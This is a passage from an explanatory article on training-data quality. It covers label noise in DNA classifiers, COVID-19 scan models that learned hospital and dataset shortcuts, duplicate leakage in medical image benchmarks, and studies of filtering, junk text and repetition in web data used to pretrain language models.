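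The researchers then changed each letter in the training pieces with a set probability and left the test pieces alone. As the probability rose, accuracy fell in a straight line, at about the same rate for all four classifiers, which is close to what "garbage in, garbage out" predicts. At about 75 percent, accuracy collapsed because the classifiers labelled almost everything adenovirus.

The researchers had not expected the collapse, but it fits the limit for random labels, (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible labels. DNA has four letters, so the limit is 75 percent if every wrong letter is equally likely. At that point the training data contain no information about the virus.

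Below that limit, the 64 noisy columns did not make up for the damage, though the theory might seem to predict that they would. One reason is that all 64 columns come from the same 101 letters, so one changed letter disturbs up to three overlapping combinations and the errors are not independent. The other is that the classifiers trained on damaged DNA and then had to sort clean DNA. In Abu Dhabi, by contrast, the training and test records came from the same hospital and had much the same errors. Budach and colleagues found a similar effect in business tables, where blanks did the most harm to models that had trained on complete records.

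The DNA experiments are also a reason to be careful when using agreement between models to find wrong labels, as other researchers do. As the damage increased, the four classifiers agreed less and less, then agreed again once they were all wrong in the same way.

### How much independent support the theory has

Lee-St. John and Bartlomiej Piechowski-Jozwiak, who wrote *From Garbage to Gold* with Jordan Lawson, also worked on the hospital study that the paper sets out to explain. Lee-St. John and Lawson have applied for a patent on methods based on the paper's theory. The hospital study inspired the theory, so it can't also serve as a test of it. Lee-St. John and colleagues say they did not formally test whether overlapping inputs protected the model from errors.

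The paper's own test is a simulation with four hidden states and 4,000 possible inputs, half of them pure noise. About 10 percent of the recorded values were wrong. A random forest given up to 1,500 inputs beat one given at most about 30 perfectly recorded inputs, even when the larger set was picked at random. But the simulated data followed the theory's assumptions, and the design made every input a weak sign, which puts a small set at a disadvantage even if it is clean. The errors were all random, so the simulation did not test errors with a shared cause.

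The mathematics has better support from other researchers. The paper cites a 2013 proof that, with enough variables, hidden factors can be estimated as accurately as if someone had observed them directly. It also cites teams that got good predictions from large, messy datasets in hospitals, finance and antibiotic research, but those teams worked before the theory existed, so they were not testing it.

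Establishing whether real data have the structure the theory needs is harder, because errors in the records also distort the standard statistical checks for it. The paper lists trials on varied real datasets as future work. A direct trial would be to train the same model on raw and corrected versions of one hospital's records, then score both models against outcomes that doctors had checked.

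## Models that diagnosed COVID-19 from scans

The Abu Dhabi team trained and tested its heart-risk model on one hospital's records, so the training and test data reflected much the same hospital habits. In 2020, researchers trying to diagnose COVID-19 from chest scans had to take images from wherever they could find them. Their models often scored above 90 percent, yet reviewers later judged none of them fit for clinical use. Some labels were doubtful, but the bigger problem was how researchers had combined the images.

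### How researchers assembled the images

Many places did not have enough laboratory tests for the virus, and researchers hoped that a chest X-ray could help. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were also scarce. One popular public collection supplied 408 X-rays from 262 patients, which its makers had collected from websites and figures in scientific papers. X-rays of people without COVID-19 were plentiful, since a single American hospital had released 112,120. Many teams combined the two kinds of source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) point out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that any consistent difference between the sources then matched the diagnosis perfectly.

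In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2020), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues examined 61 papers in detail. Sixteen of them took comparison patients from a collection of chest X-rays of children aged one to five, often without mentioning their ages. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well by telling adults from children.

Other people merged the public collections and released the results under new names. Roberts and colleagues call these "Frankenstein datasets". The makers of one such dataset didn't notice that a collection they included already contained another. Splitting a dataset like this at random was likely to put copies of the same scan in both the training data and the test set.

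### The review's verdict

Roberts and colleagues searched for papers that appeared between 1 January and 3 October 2020 and found 2,212. Screening reduced these to 415 and then 319, of which only 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review. (The count is 62 in the version published in 2021, according to the University of Cambridge.) The reviewers concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

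The reviewers checked how each team had chosen its patients, assigned the labels and tested its model, but did not run the models themselves. In 45 of the 61 papers, the choice of patients carried a high risk of bias. In 47, the test data came only from the same source as the training data. Thirteen papers reported a test on outside data, but one of those used a collection that contained the images its model had trained on. The review may have missed some good models, since it excluded several papers from leading journals for describing their methods too briefly.

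Michael Roberts said that an algorithm is "only as good as the data it's trained on", which is close to "garbage in, garbage out". The statement is true of these models, but someone who checked each image and label individually could have judged nearly all of them acceptable.

### How correct data can teach the wrong lesson

Suppose Hospital A mostly treats COVID-19 patients and Hospital B mostly treats other people. Researchers collect scans of 1,000 patients from each hospital, and 980 of the patients at A have COVID-19, compared with 20 at B. Every scan is sharp and every label is correct. Staff at A mark the patient's left side with a round "L" in the corner of the image, while staff at B use a square one.

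A model that uses only the marker, and labels a patient "COVID-19" when it is round, correctly classifies 980 of A's patients and 980 of B's, or 98 percent. The researchers set aside a random fifth of the scans for testing. Those scans come from the same two hospitals, so the model scores about 98 percent on them too. Hospital C, which uses round markers for everyone, then tests the model on 100 patients with COVID-19 and 100 without. The model labels all 200 "COVID-19" and is right half the time, no better than chance.

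The model may fail in the same way even if it has also learned to recognise signs in the lungs that point to the right answer for 80 percent of patients. A round marker makes the odds of COVID-19 49 to 1 (980 to 20). Clear lungs divide those odds by four (80 to 20), to about 12 to 1, so the best answer for a patient with a round marker and clear lungs is still "COVID-19". At Hospital C, the model therefore still gives everyone the same diagnosis. It does rank C's patients better than chance, with an AUC of 0.80, because it gives patients with signs in the lungs odds of 196 to 1 and the others 12 to 1.

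The labels are all correct, so relabeling the scans can't help. Collecting ten times as many scans from A and B wouldn't help either, because the marker would predict the diagnosis just as well.

### What the COVID-19 models relied on

DeGrave and colleagues used the same approach as the published models, training a standard network on the 408 positive scans and the American hospital's negative ones. The network did very well on new scans from those sources, but it lost half of its predictive performance on scans from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

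They then trained models on the Valencia scans, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative scans came from one region. These models also did well on scans from their own sources and badly on scans from other sources. The negative scans came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods. These differences may have been enough to create a shortcut.

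Simpler models had the same problem, so the network's size did not cause the gap. The gap also remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Valencia scan as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so harder-to-read scans from the Spanish patients did not fully explain it either.

To see what the models relied on, the researchers calculated which pixels had the most influence on each answer. Some were in the lungs, but others were at the edges of the image or on the letters that mark left and right. They swapped these letters between a positive and a negative scan. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative scan and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. In another negative scan, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they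 tend to appear in the positive scans, and the odds rose by a factor of about 700. These numbers come from individual scans and may not be typical.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a network to redraw negative scans as positive ones. It added the cloudy areas in the lungs that radiologists look for, and it often changed the markers and the edges too. The models could therefore learn real signs of the disease alongside the shortcuts, like the second model in the two-hospital example. The researchers attribute less than half of the models' performance to real signs, because half of it disappeared at new hospitals and some of the rest probably came from shortcuts that work anywhere. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that this kind of training data lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets".

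### Copies in the test set

Duplicate scans can raise a model's test score even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. Suppose one collection has 600 scans and another has 400, of which 300 are copies from the first. Someone merges them into 1,000 files and picks 800 at random for training, leaving 200 for testing. In the merged set, 600 files have a copy, and each copy has an 80 percent chance of being in the training data. About 48 percent of the test files therefore have a copy in the training data. A model that has memorized every copy and gets 70 percent of new scans right will score about 84 percent (0.48 × 100 + 0.52 × 70).

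Merging of this kind continued after the pandemic. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, gathered 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,000 pairs of duplicates among 65,000 images, so many of those images must have more than one copy. One set of liver scans circulates under two names, LiTS and MSD03. Two larger collections include it, and a third collection includes both of those. Someone who trains on one of these and tests on another may not notice that they overlap.

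Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, checked the public collections used in much of the research on detecting brain tumours in MRI scans. In the most widely used collection, 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8 percent) had a near-duplicate in the training data. The researchers trained nine kinds of network and found that the average score rose by 0.9 points when they removed the copies, although they had expected the copies to have inflated the scores.

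The best network scored 95.0 percent both with and without the copies. Even if it had got every copy right from memory, this could have raised its score by only about two points, because it would still have needed about 93 percent on the other images to average 95. Memorised copies could have raised the weakest network's score more, but its score rose from 58.9 to 62.2 percent without the copies, so the copied images were probably harder than the rest. Vangala and colleagues suggest that the networks did not memorise individual scans because training was too short and altered the images too much. Longer training might have given a different result.

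Different scans of the same patient can also leak information between training and test data. A major source for the brain collection has 3,064 images from 233 patients. Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 test images to this source, and for 192 of them the training data included another image of the same patient.

For comparison, they searched for duplicates in the children's chest X-rays that many COVID-19 papers had used, and found none shared between the training and test sets. The problem in 2020 came from combining those X-rays with scans of adults.

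### Predicting the diagnosis without looking at the picture

The more serious fault in the brain collection is that the images without tumours come from one source and those with tumours come from others, so a model can use signs of the source as a shortcut. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple model on technical details of each file, such as its size, dimensions and compression settings. It identified which images had tumours with 95.9 percent accuracy (averaged over the two classes). ResNet-50, a standard network that used the images themselves, scored 96.7 percent, and the best network scored 98.9 percent.

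The networks received only the pixels at a fixed size, not the file details. But each source's equipment and processing can leave traces in the pixels, so a high score on this task is weak evidence that a network recognises tumours.

The evidence is better when the model must also name the type of tumour. File details alone gave 65.2 percent on that task and the best network scored 95.0, so the networks must have used something more. Their scores also fell by only three points on average on 559 images from another collection, after the researchers removed all the overlapping images. The COVID-19 models' scores fell much more, although the second collection might contain some of the same shortcuts.

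Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, looked for shortcuts in six public mammography datasets. They trained small models on information that should be unrelated to cancer and planned to stop work on any dataset where the AUC reached 0.60. In a Saudi dataset, image dimensions alone separated suspicious breasts from normal ones with an AUC of 1.00 in one copy and 0.98 in another. No image size occurred in both classes. Scaling all the images to the same size did not remove the shortcut, and simple measures of texture still gave an AUC of 0.85.

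Three of the six datasets failed at least one check. The other three passed, but Toufah and colleagues had run only one or two checks on each. They use part of a Chinese dataset to show how little a pass can mean. It passed the checks for size and texture, but the serial number in each patient's identifier alone predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.99. A network given only the image can't use the number, but the result suggests that the makers numbered cancer patients and other patients in separate blocks, and any change in equipment between blocks could show in the images.

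*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative COVID-19 scans differ in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other kinds of shortcut.

### How early choices cause late failures

A team that picked a convenient source of negative scans in spring 2020 might learn that this was a mistake only when another hospital tried its model. Sambasivan and colleagues call this kind of delayed damage a data cascade in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). They interviewed 53 people who built AI for uses such as health care, road safety and wildlife protection, 23 of them in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The interviews took place by video between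 May and July 2020 and lasted about 75 minutes each.

Ninety-two percent described at least one cascade, and 45 percent described two or more in a single project. The interviewers sorted the causes into four groups.

| Cause | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data tidier than the real world | 54.7% | Weather moved a traffic camera, and the system stopped detecting violations |
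| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4% | A model predicted where poachers would strike from data that lacked most past attacks |
| Data collectors with other priorities | 32.1% | A GPS app recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Poor documentation | 20.8% | Collaborators changed a data format, which cost four months of medical robotics data |

Cascades in the first group took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after the system was in use. This was partly because teams judged their data by the model's accuracy. As with the two hospitals, a model can be very accurate on a test set from the same source even when the data are useless for the purpose. Sambasivan and colleagues also found that the people they interviewed got little credit for work on data and had mostly been taught with small, clean datasets.

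The 92 percent figure is not an estimate for the whole industry. The interviewers found participants partly through their own contacts, chose people working on high-stakes projects, and relied on what those people remembered.

Interviews from 2026 suggest that the problem also occurs in organisations with mature data practices. Interviewees told Gopinath and colleagues that a fault can pass through several stages that each look correct, because each team checks its own stage and nobody is responsible for the whole chain. One said that "any data without lineage is not trustable" (lineage is a record of where data came from and how it has changed).

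Another of their interviewees worked with vehicle crash data. The most violent crashes destroy the recording equipment, so a team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the worst 10 percent, which the interviewee estimated include 95 percent of the fatal ones. As with the two hospitals, every record in such a dataset can be correct. The 19 machine learning experts interviewed for *The Grind for Good Data* (Cha, Oh and colleagues, 2022) saw checking by hand as unavoidable, but checking individual records would not reveal the missing crashes.

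### The remedies and what they miss

Testing on scans from other hospitals exposed flaws in the COVID-19 models, but it can miss shortcuts that also work there. For example, patients who are too ill to stand often have their X-ray taken from the front instead of from behind, so a model that recognises only the direction will do fairly well at most hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can detect both the direction and the patient's sex in scans from hospitals they have never seen. The outside data may also overlap with the training data. If a team trained on the large brain collection and tested on another one, called SARTAJ, about four out of five test images would already be in the training collection.

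Splitting the data by patient keeps all of one person's scans in either the training set or the test set, but it requires reliable identifiers. The public brain collections had none, which is why Vangala and colleagues could trace only 201 of the 1,600 test images. Merging archives can also leave one person with several identifiers, as *Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories* (2026) warns, and a split by identifier could then put that person's scans in both sets.

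Splitting the data by hospital would catch the round marker. But if all the positive scans come from one hospital and all the negative ones from another, the team can't hold out either hospital, because the model would then have only one kind of patient to learn from.

The simplest search for duplicates compares file hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. *LENS-GRF* (2026), a paper on grading acne from photographs, notes that this finds only exact copies. A cropped version of a photo, or a second photo of the same person, will have a different hash.

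Looser codes that allow for small changes can mistake different images for copies. One common type flagged 93 percent of the test images in the children's X-ray collection as copies because chest X-rays look much alike, so Vangala and colleagues compared the pixels directly. But searching for duplicates doesn't reveal shortcuts, and a team whose score held steady after it deleted the copies might wrongly conclude that the dataset was sound.

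Collecting more scans doesn't necessarily help either, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. The paper presents software that summarises a large collection and picks out images for people to review, so developers can correct for imbalances before training.

Records of where data came from let developers spot overlaps before training. Kirchhoff and colleagues propose a standard record that lists a collection's sources, its known overlaps and the duplicates its makers removed. They also published codes for their 565,000 scans so that others can search for matches. Gopinath and colleagues also propose recording whether data are observed, generated by a model or checked by a person. The European Union's AI Act already includes rules on the origin of data for high-risk systems.

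But a record only helps if people use it. The description of the large brain collection lists SARTAJ as one of its sources, yet papers have treated the two as separate datasets. Even a perfect record of Hospitals A and B would leave the shortcut in place because, as Toufah and colleagues note, documentation does not test whether something irrelevant predicts the label.

The most direct fix is to collect scans of sick and healthy people at the same hospitals, with the same equipment and processing. When it is too late for that, researchers can check for a suspected shortcut by building a test set in which it no longer predicts the answer. Toufah and colleagues cite an earlier study of a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays. When the test set was balanced so that patient characteristics and hospital procedures no longer predicted a fracture, the model did no better than chance. A hospital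 can only run this test on things it has recorded, so if it never noted which machine took each X-ray, it can't check whether its model relies on the machine.

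## Language models trained on filtered and unfiltered web pages

The teams that tried to diagnose COVID-19 had too few scans and used whatever they could find, but developers of language models can get far more text from the web than they want. Much of it is advertising, menus, machine-made lists and copies of other pages, and developers usually discard most of the text before pretraining. In May 2026, three Stanford researchers reported that a large enough model, trained for long enough, performs better without this filtering.

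### Common Crawl and its filters

Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly adds new snapshots of web pages. The archive stores pages as the code a browser would receive, so a program first has to extract the readable text, and this step already affects quality. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) ran three such programs on the same 10,000 files. Two fast ones extracted about 280 billion tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). The third took seven to eleven times as long and extracted 137 billion, but a model trained on its text scored higher on standard tests.

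*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared five ways of filtering random samples from about 240 trillion tokens of web pages that Common Crawl had collected before 2023.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two uses of words such as "the", "of" and "and" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
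| English | Pages that a language classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three filters and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass a search for copies and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline are the recipes behind two well-known public datasets. The quality classifier is a small program trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from a chosen set of good examples. For DCLM-Baseline, those examples were simple explanations from a Reddit forum and sample instructions and answers for chatbots.

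Filters also remove good pages. One common rule drops any page on which fewer than 80 percent of the characters are letters. This catches garbled text, but it also catches pages full of formulas. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, found that the usual set of rules kept 12.7 billion of 39.1 billion pages. They loosened the rules and exempted pages on mathematics, science and programming, and 34.2 billion pages passed. After further cleaning with a model that scored the writing, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters that beat models trained on leading public datasets by 1.8 percent on average. (Many recipes remove offensive text too, although some exposure to it may make a model easier to correct later.)

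### Training with no limit on computing

Researchers normally compare filters at a fixed amount of training compute. Mohri and colleagues instead looked for the lowest loss that training on each dataset could reach, with any model size and any number of passes through the data. This was not feasible for all of Common Crawl, so they drew a random sample of 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions of it. They trained models with between 15 million and 7 billion parameters, varying the number of passes.

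The loss was measured on three other collections: cleaned web pages, educational pages and textbook-style articles written by a model. All three are tidier than Common Crawl, so the unfiltered sample had no advantage from resembling the test data.

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on text from the four looser filters than on unfiltered text, and even after 100 billion tokens of training the unfiltered text looked unlikely ever to catch up. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions after enough passes through the data, and larger models reached that point sooner. A model with a billion parameters trained on unfiltered text reached the lowest loss, 3.37.

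The filtered versions did worse largely because they had too little text. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is 6.6 billion tokens for a model with 330 million parameters. Such a model would pass about 10 times through the unfiltered sample, 76 times through the RefinedWeb version and 470 times through the DCLM-Baseline version, which had only 14 million tokens left. A model that goes through the same pages hundreds of times gains little from the later passes and starts to memorise the text. To check whether this extreme shortage had decided the result, Mohri and colleagues gave the DCLM-Baseline models 100 million tokens instead. The unfiltered sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

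Even the full DCLM-Baseline dataset has only 3.8 trillion tokens, while a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion by the rule of thumb. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues warn that heavily filtered datasets will become too small as developers spend more on computing. Earlier, in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) found that aggressive filtering of sources like Common Crawl made a language model worse at many tasks, and suggested that the filter's score no longer matched what the developers wanted.

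### Random strings and scrambled pages

Mohri and colleagues added junk data to test how much a model can tolerate. For one kind, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random, which gave pages that begin like "htb hqovl bwdws". For the other, they took real pages from elsewhere in Common Crawl and put the words in random order. In the most extreme mixture, the scrambled pages outnumbered the intact text eight to one.

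Both kinds of gibberish hurt the model with 15 million parameters. Larger models reached nearly the same loss with gibberish as without it, and a small amount, 20 percent, helped slightly. The researchers are unsure why it helped. The gibberish may have discouraged memorising, or the random words may have been more like real text than intended.

The scrambled pages were more useful. At 330 million parameters, every mixture except the eight-to-one mixture beat the intact sample after about 11 billion tokens of training, and the loss on the eight-to-one mixture was still falling when training stopped. A scrambled page still holds information about which words belong together. If someone shuffles "The capital of France is Paris", a model can still learn that "France" and "Paris" are related, and the intact sample did not contain these pages.

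A further test suggests that the models could detect within a few words whether a page was scrambled and adjust their predictions. When Mohri and colleagues scored only the first token of each document, the advantage of the model trained on scrambled pages disappeared. At the first token, there is no earlier text to show whether the page is scrambled, so the model's predictions have to allow for both possibilities. Images of pure static were similarly harmless in experiments by Rolnick and colleagues.

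### Why a small model needs the filter

Distinguishing junk from good text uses some of a model's parameters, and a small model has few to spare. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a much simpler, linear model, whose capacity is its rank, the number of separate links between inputs and outputs it can hold.

Suppose one page in ten is useful and the rest are junk. On a useful page, the model receives a number A and should copy it to its first output. On a junk page, it receives a number B and should copy it to its second output. Both numbers have an average square of 1. The error is the squared difference between the model's output and the correct output, so if the model outputs zero instead of the page's number, the average error is 1.

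| Model | Error on useful pages | Error on junk pages | Average error in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity 1, learns the useful link | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Capacity 1, learns the junk link | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Capacity 2, learns both links | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training reduces the average error, so the model with capacity one learns the junk link and is useless on the pages that matter. No blend of the two links brings the average error below 0.1. The junk does not harm a model with capacity two.

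The smaller model can learn the useful link even with an imperfect filter. If the filter removes 95 percent of the junk and keeps all the useful pages, 10 useful pages remain for every 4.5 junk ones. Learning the useful link then gives an average error of 0.31 and learning the junk link gives 0.69, so the model learns the useful one. The model with capacity two gains nothing from the filter. Real filters also discard useful pages, so they can easily leave a model with room for both links worse off.

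Mohri and colleagues prove the general version. With many tasks, the best model of a given capacity keeps the strongest links, and its error comes from the ones it has to leave out. A link's strength depends partly on how common the task is. The proof covers linear models, which real language models are not, and it assumes unlimited data and inputs that never overlap between tasks. The researchers offer it as an explanation after the fact, so it isn't independent evidence, but it agrees with the experiments, in which whether junk did harm depended on model size.

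### Pages that give false answers

Extra capacity helps only if the model can tell junk from good text. A page that states "The capital of France is Copenhagen" looks like any other page about France but gives a different answer to the same question. This distinguishes answer errors from junk data. Mohri and colleagues expect a model that reads enough such pages to learn the wrong capital, though they did not train a model on false pages to test this. The image classifiers went wrong in the same way.

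One way to work out when a filter helps is to treat a trained model as a weighted vote among the training examples that resemble the question. If 90 of 100 relevant pages give the right answer, a filter that keeps half of the right pages and a tenth of the wrong ones leaves 45 right and 1 wrong, which raises the share of right answers from 90 to 98 percent. A filter that keeps one right page in a hundred and one wrong page in twenty leaves an average of 0.9 right and 0.5 wrong, which lowers the share to 64 percent. A filter helps only if it keeps a larger fraction of the right pages than of the wrong ones, and there is no particular reason to expect that of a rule that counts stop words.

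The case for leaving Common Crawl unfiltered depends on false pages being rare. Mohri and colleagues briefly checked this using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions used to test models' general knowledge. For four subjects, they searched Common Crawl for pages containing a question's keywords and used the language model GPT-5 mini to classify each page as supporting the correct answer, contradicting it or doing neither.

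| Subject | Supporting pages (average) | Contradicting pages (average) |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1. But the researchers chose subjects like world religions because their keywords are very rare, and a page that uses a rare technical term was probably written by someone who knows the subject or copied from someone who does. Common misconceptions about diet or vaccines would be a harder test. In all four subjects, most of the pages neither supported nor contradicted the answer, and a single model judged all the pages. The check makes it unlikely that the web is full of wrong answers to exam questions, but it has little bearing on topics where many people make the same mistake.

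### How far away the crossover is

Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on larger samples, up to 10 billion tokens, and models needed much more training before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion. A sample 15 times as large therefore took about 150 times as much training. With 80 million parameters, unfiltered text gave better results on the smallest sample but never caught up on the largest.

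From these crossing points they estimated how much computing it would take to reach the crossover with the full 240 trillion tokens. They made one estimate assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and another assuming four passes through the data, and both came out near 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest present training runs, which they put at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations based on a 2025 document, and ten times the 10²⁹ forecast they cite for 2030.

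Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 10³⁰ operations would be enough to train a model with 17 trillion parameters on about 42 passes through the pool, or one with 170 trillion parameters on four passes.

The extrapolation is also long, since the full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample. It covers only the crossover with RefinedWeb, and a better filter could push the crossover further out. The paper's title refers to an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that clever human designs tend to lose to simple methods once computing becomes cheap enough. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever computing is the limit, as it currently is everywhere.

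### Filters at ordinary budgets

When developers can train on only a fraction of the available text, filtering determines which pages they use, and they don't face the shortage that favoured the unfiltered sample. Several teams have found clear gains from filtering under those conditions.

The FLUX recipe deletes bad lines from pages that older recipes would drop entirely. Gowtham and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens of FLUX text, and it averaged 51.9 percent on a group of standard tests. A model trained on DCLM text averaged 50.5 percent, a score the FLUX model reached with 34 percent less computing. The researchers also measured each stage of the recipe in a smaller model.

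| Stages applied | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text extraction only | 41.2 |
| + rules | 42.4 |
| + removal of copies | 45.5 |
| + quality classifiers | 48.2 |

Removing duplicates helped about as much as the quality classifiers. Part of the gain from the classifiers was to be expected, because the team trained one of them to recognise pages that resemble practice questions from the same nine tests. On MMLU alone, the lead over DCLM was 0.16 points (32.14 against 31.98), which is too small to mean much.

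In the Google paper *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge web pages. Rating billions of pages this way would be too expensive, so their program first groups similar pages into a tree of clusters. The language model then rates up to 100 passages from a cluster, and the program keeps the whole cluster if they are good, drops it if they are bad, and splits it into smaller clusters if they are mixed. The language model rated fewer than 10 percent of the passages. They trained models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each, and filtering raised the models' test scores by 1 to 5 percent relative to a random selection.

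All three source datasets were already filtered to some degree, so the comparison is milder than it sounds. One had only 173 billion tokens, so a selection of 172 billion should hardly differ from the whole. Yet scores still improved on some tests with every dataset, which suggests something other than the choice of pages contributed.

Noise can also do a lot of harm when the amount of training is fixed. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the training passages with random tokens, and the models had a higher loss on clean text. This is compatible with the gibberish result because Mohri and colleagues added their gibberish to an intact sample and trained for as long as it took. Guo and colleagues kept the length of training the same, so the model saw one fewer real passage for each random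 one. The image-label experiments of Rolnick and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues differed in the same way.

Guo and colleagues also found a partial remedy that takes little compute. Before normal training, they briefly trained the model on sequences generated by 1,000 small, randomly initialized networks. These sequences look like noise but have some regularity. With 15 percent noise, a billion-parameter model then needed 49 percent fewer tokens of real text to reach the same loss. Models trained without this warm-up learned to use random tokens to predict other random tokens, which fits the idea that junk takes up capacity.

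### What a quality classifier selects

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested developers' usual assumption that a quality classifier finds the pages most like its good examples. They trained models with 350 million parameters on more and more strictly filtered text. Scores on a set of school science questions generally rose as the filter got stricter, but the loss on the good examples mostly fell at first and then rose again. With two of the example sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

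This happens because the classifier has learned to separate the good examples from ordinary web pages, so its score depends on how much more common a kind of page is among the good examples than on the web. Suppose how-to guides make up 10 percent of the good examples and 10 percent of the web, while physics lessons make up 2 percent of the good examples and 0.1 percent of the web. The ratio is 1 for the guides and 20 for the physics lessons. A strict filter therefore keeps the physics lessons and drops the guides, although the guides are five times as common among the good examples.

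The filter in effect also drops the good examples that resemble ordinary web pages, which helps test scores because those tend to be the worst ones. When there were enough good examples for a fair comparison, text chosen by the classifier could even train a better model than the good examples did. Nait Saada and colleagues also used only filters that left enough text to train on without repeating any, so they avoided the one condition under which Mohri and colleagues saw filtering fail.

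Mohri and colleagues judged models mainly by their loss on other text, and a filter can raise test scores without lowering that loss. They report roughly the same trends on three sets of questions, but those results were much noisier. The crossover could well lie further out for a developer who cares about answering questions.

Classifiers can also mistake style for content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. They then scored both versions with three classifiers that rate how educational a page is, from 0 to 5. The average score from the most widely used one, FineWeb-Edu, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, 5 to 7 percent of the pages passed the usual threshold of 3 only after the rewrite.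 (Rewriting poor pages is also a way to make training data, but that is a different use.)

The fault lies partly in the classifiers' training labels, which a language model wrote. People who rated 100 of the pages using the same instructions scored them 0.77 points lower on average than the language model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked the pages whose scores had changed the most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. But a classifier trained on overgenerous ratings will also overrate pages when it scores billions of them, and anyone who wants a page in the training data can exploit that by writing it like an encyclopaedia.

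### Repeated pages

Copies are extremely common, though they are not false and most are not gibberish. When Li and colleagues built CuraWeb from twelve years of Common Crawl, removing exact copies reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Many of the remaining documents were near-copies. Some clusters held hundreds of thousands of pages with the same template and different numbers, such as a salary calculator for each state.

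In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated 0.1 percent of the training data 100 times, so that copies made up about 10 percent of what the model trained on. A model with 800 million parameters then performed only about as well as one with 400 million. They suggested that memorising the copies had taken up much of the model's capacity, and found that the repetition particularly damaged the parts that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text.

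Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with modern models of 34 to 344 million parameters. Repeated documents always made up 10 percent of the training, but ranged from many documents repeated a few times to a few documents repeated many times. The loss was highest between these extremes.

A document that appears three times has little more influence than one that appears once. A model can memorise a tiny set of documents that appear thousands of times, after which they have almost no effect because there is hardly any loss left to reduce on them. The most harmful set is small enough to memorise but large enough that doing so uses up much of the model's capacity. For the model with 344 million parameters, this was about 4.5 million tokens repeated 155 times. The loss rose by only a few percent, but a model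 trained without copies would have reached the same loss with two-thirds of the computation.

Larger models were harmed less by junk but more by repeated documents. The repeats wasted 19 percent of the computing for the smallest model and 33 percent for the largest. The most harmful number of repeats fell from about 1,400 to 155 as the models grew. If that trend continued, a model with 3.4 billion parameters would be harmed most by documents repeated about 16 times, which must be far more common on the web than documents repeated 1,400 times. Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against treating the trend as an exact prediction for very large models. They also tested only exact copies of whole documents, and they converted loss into computing using a curve through six points.

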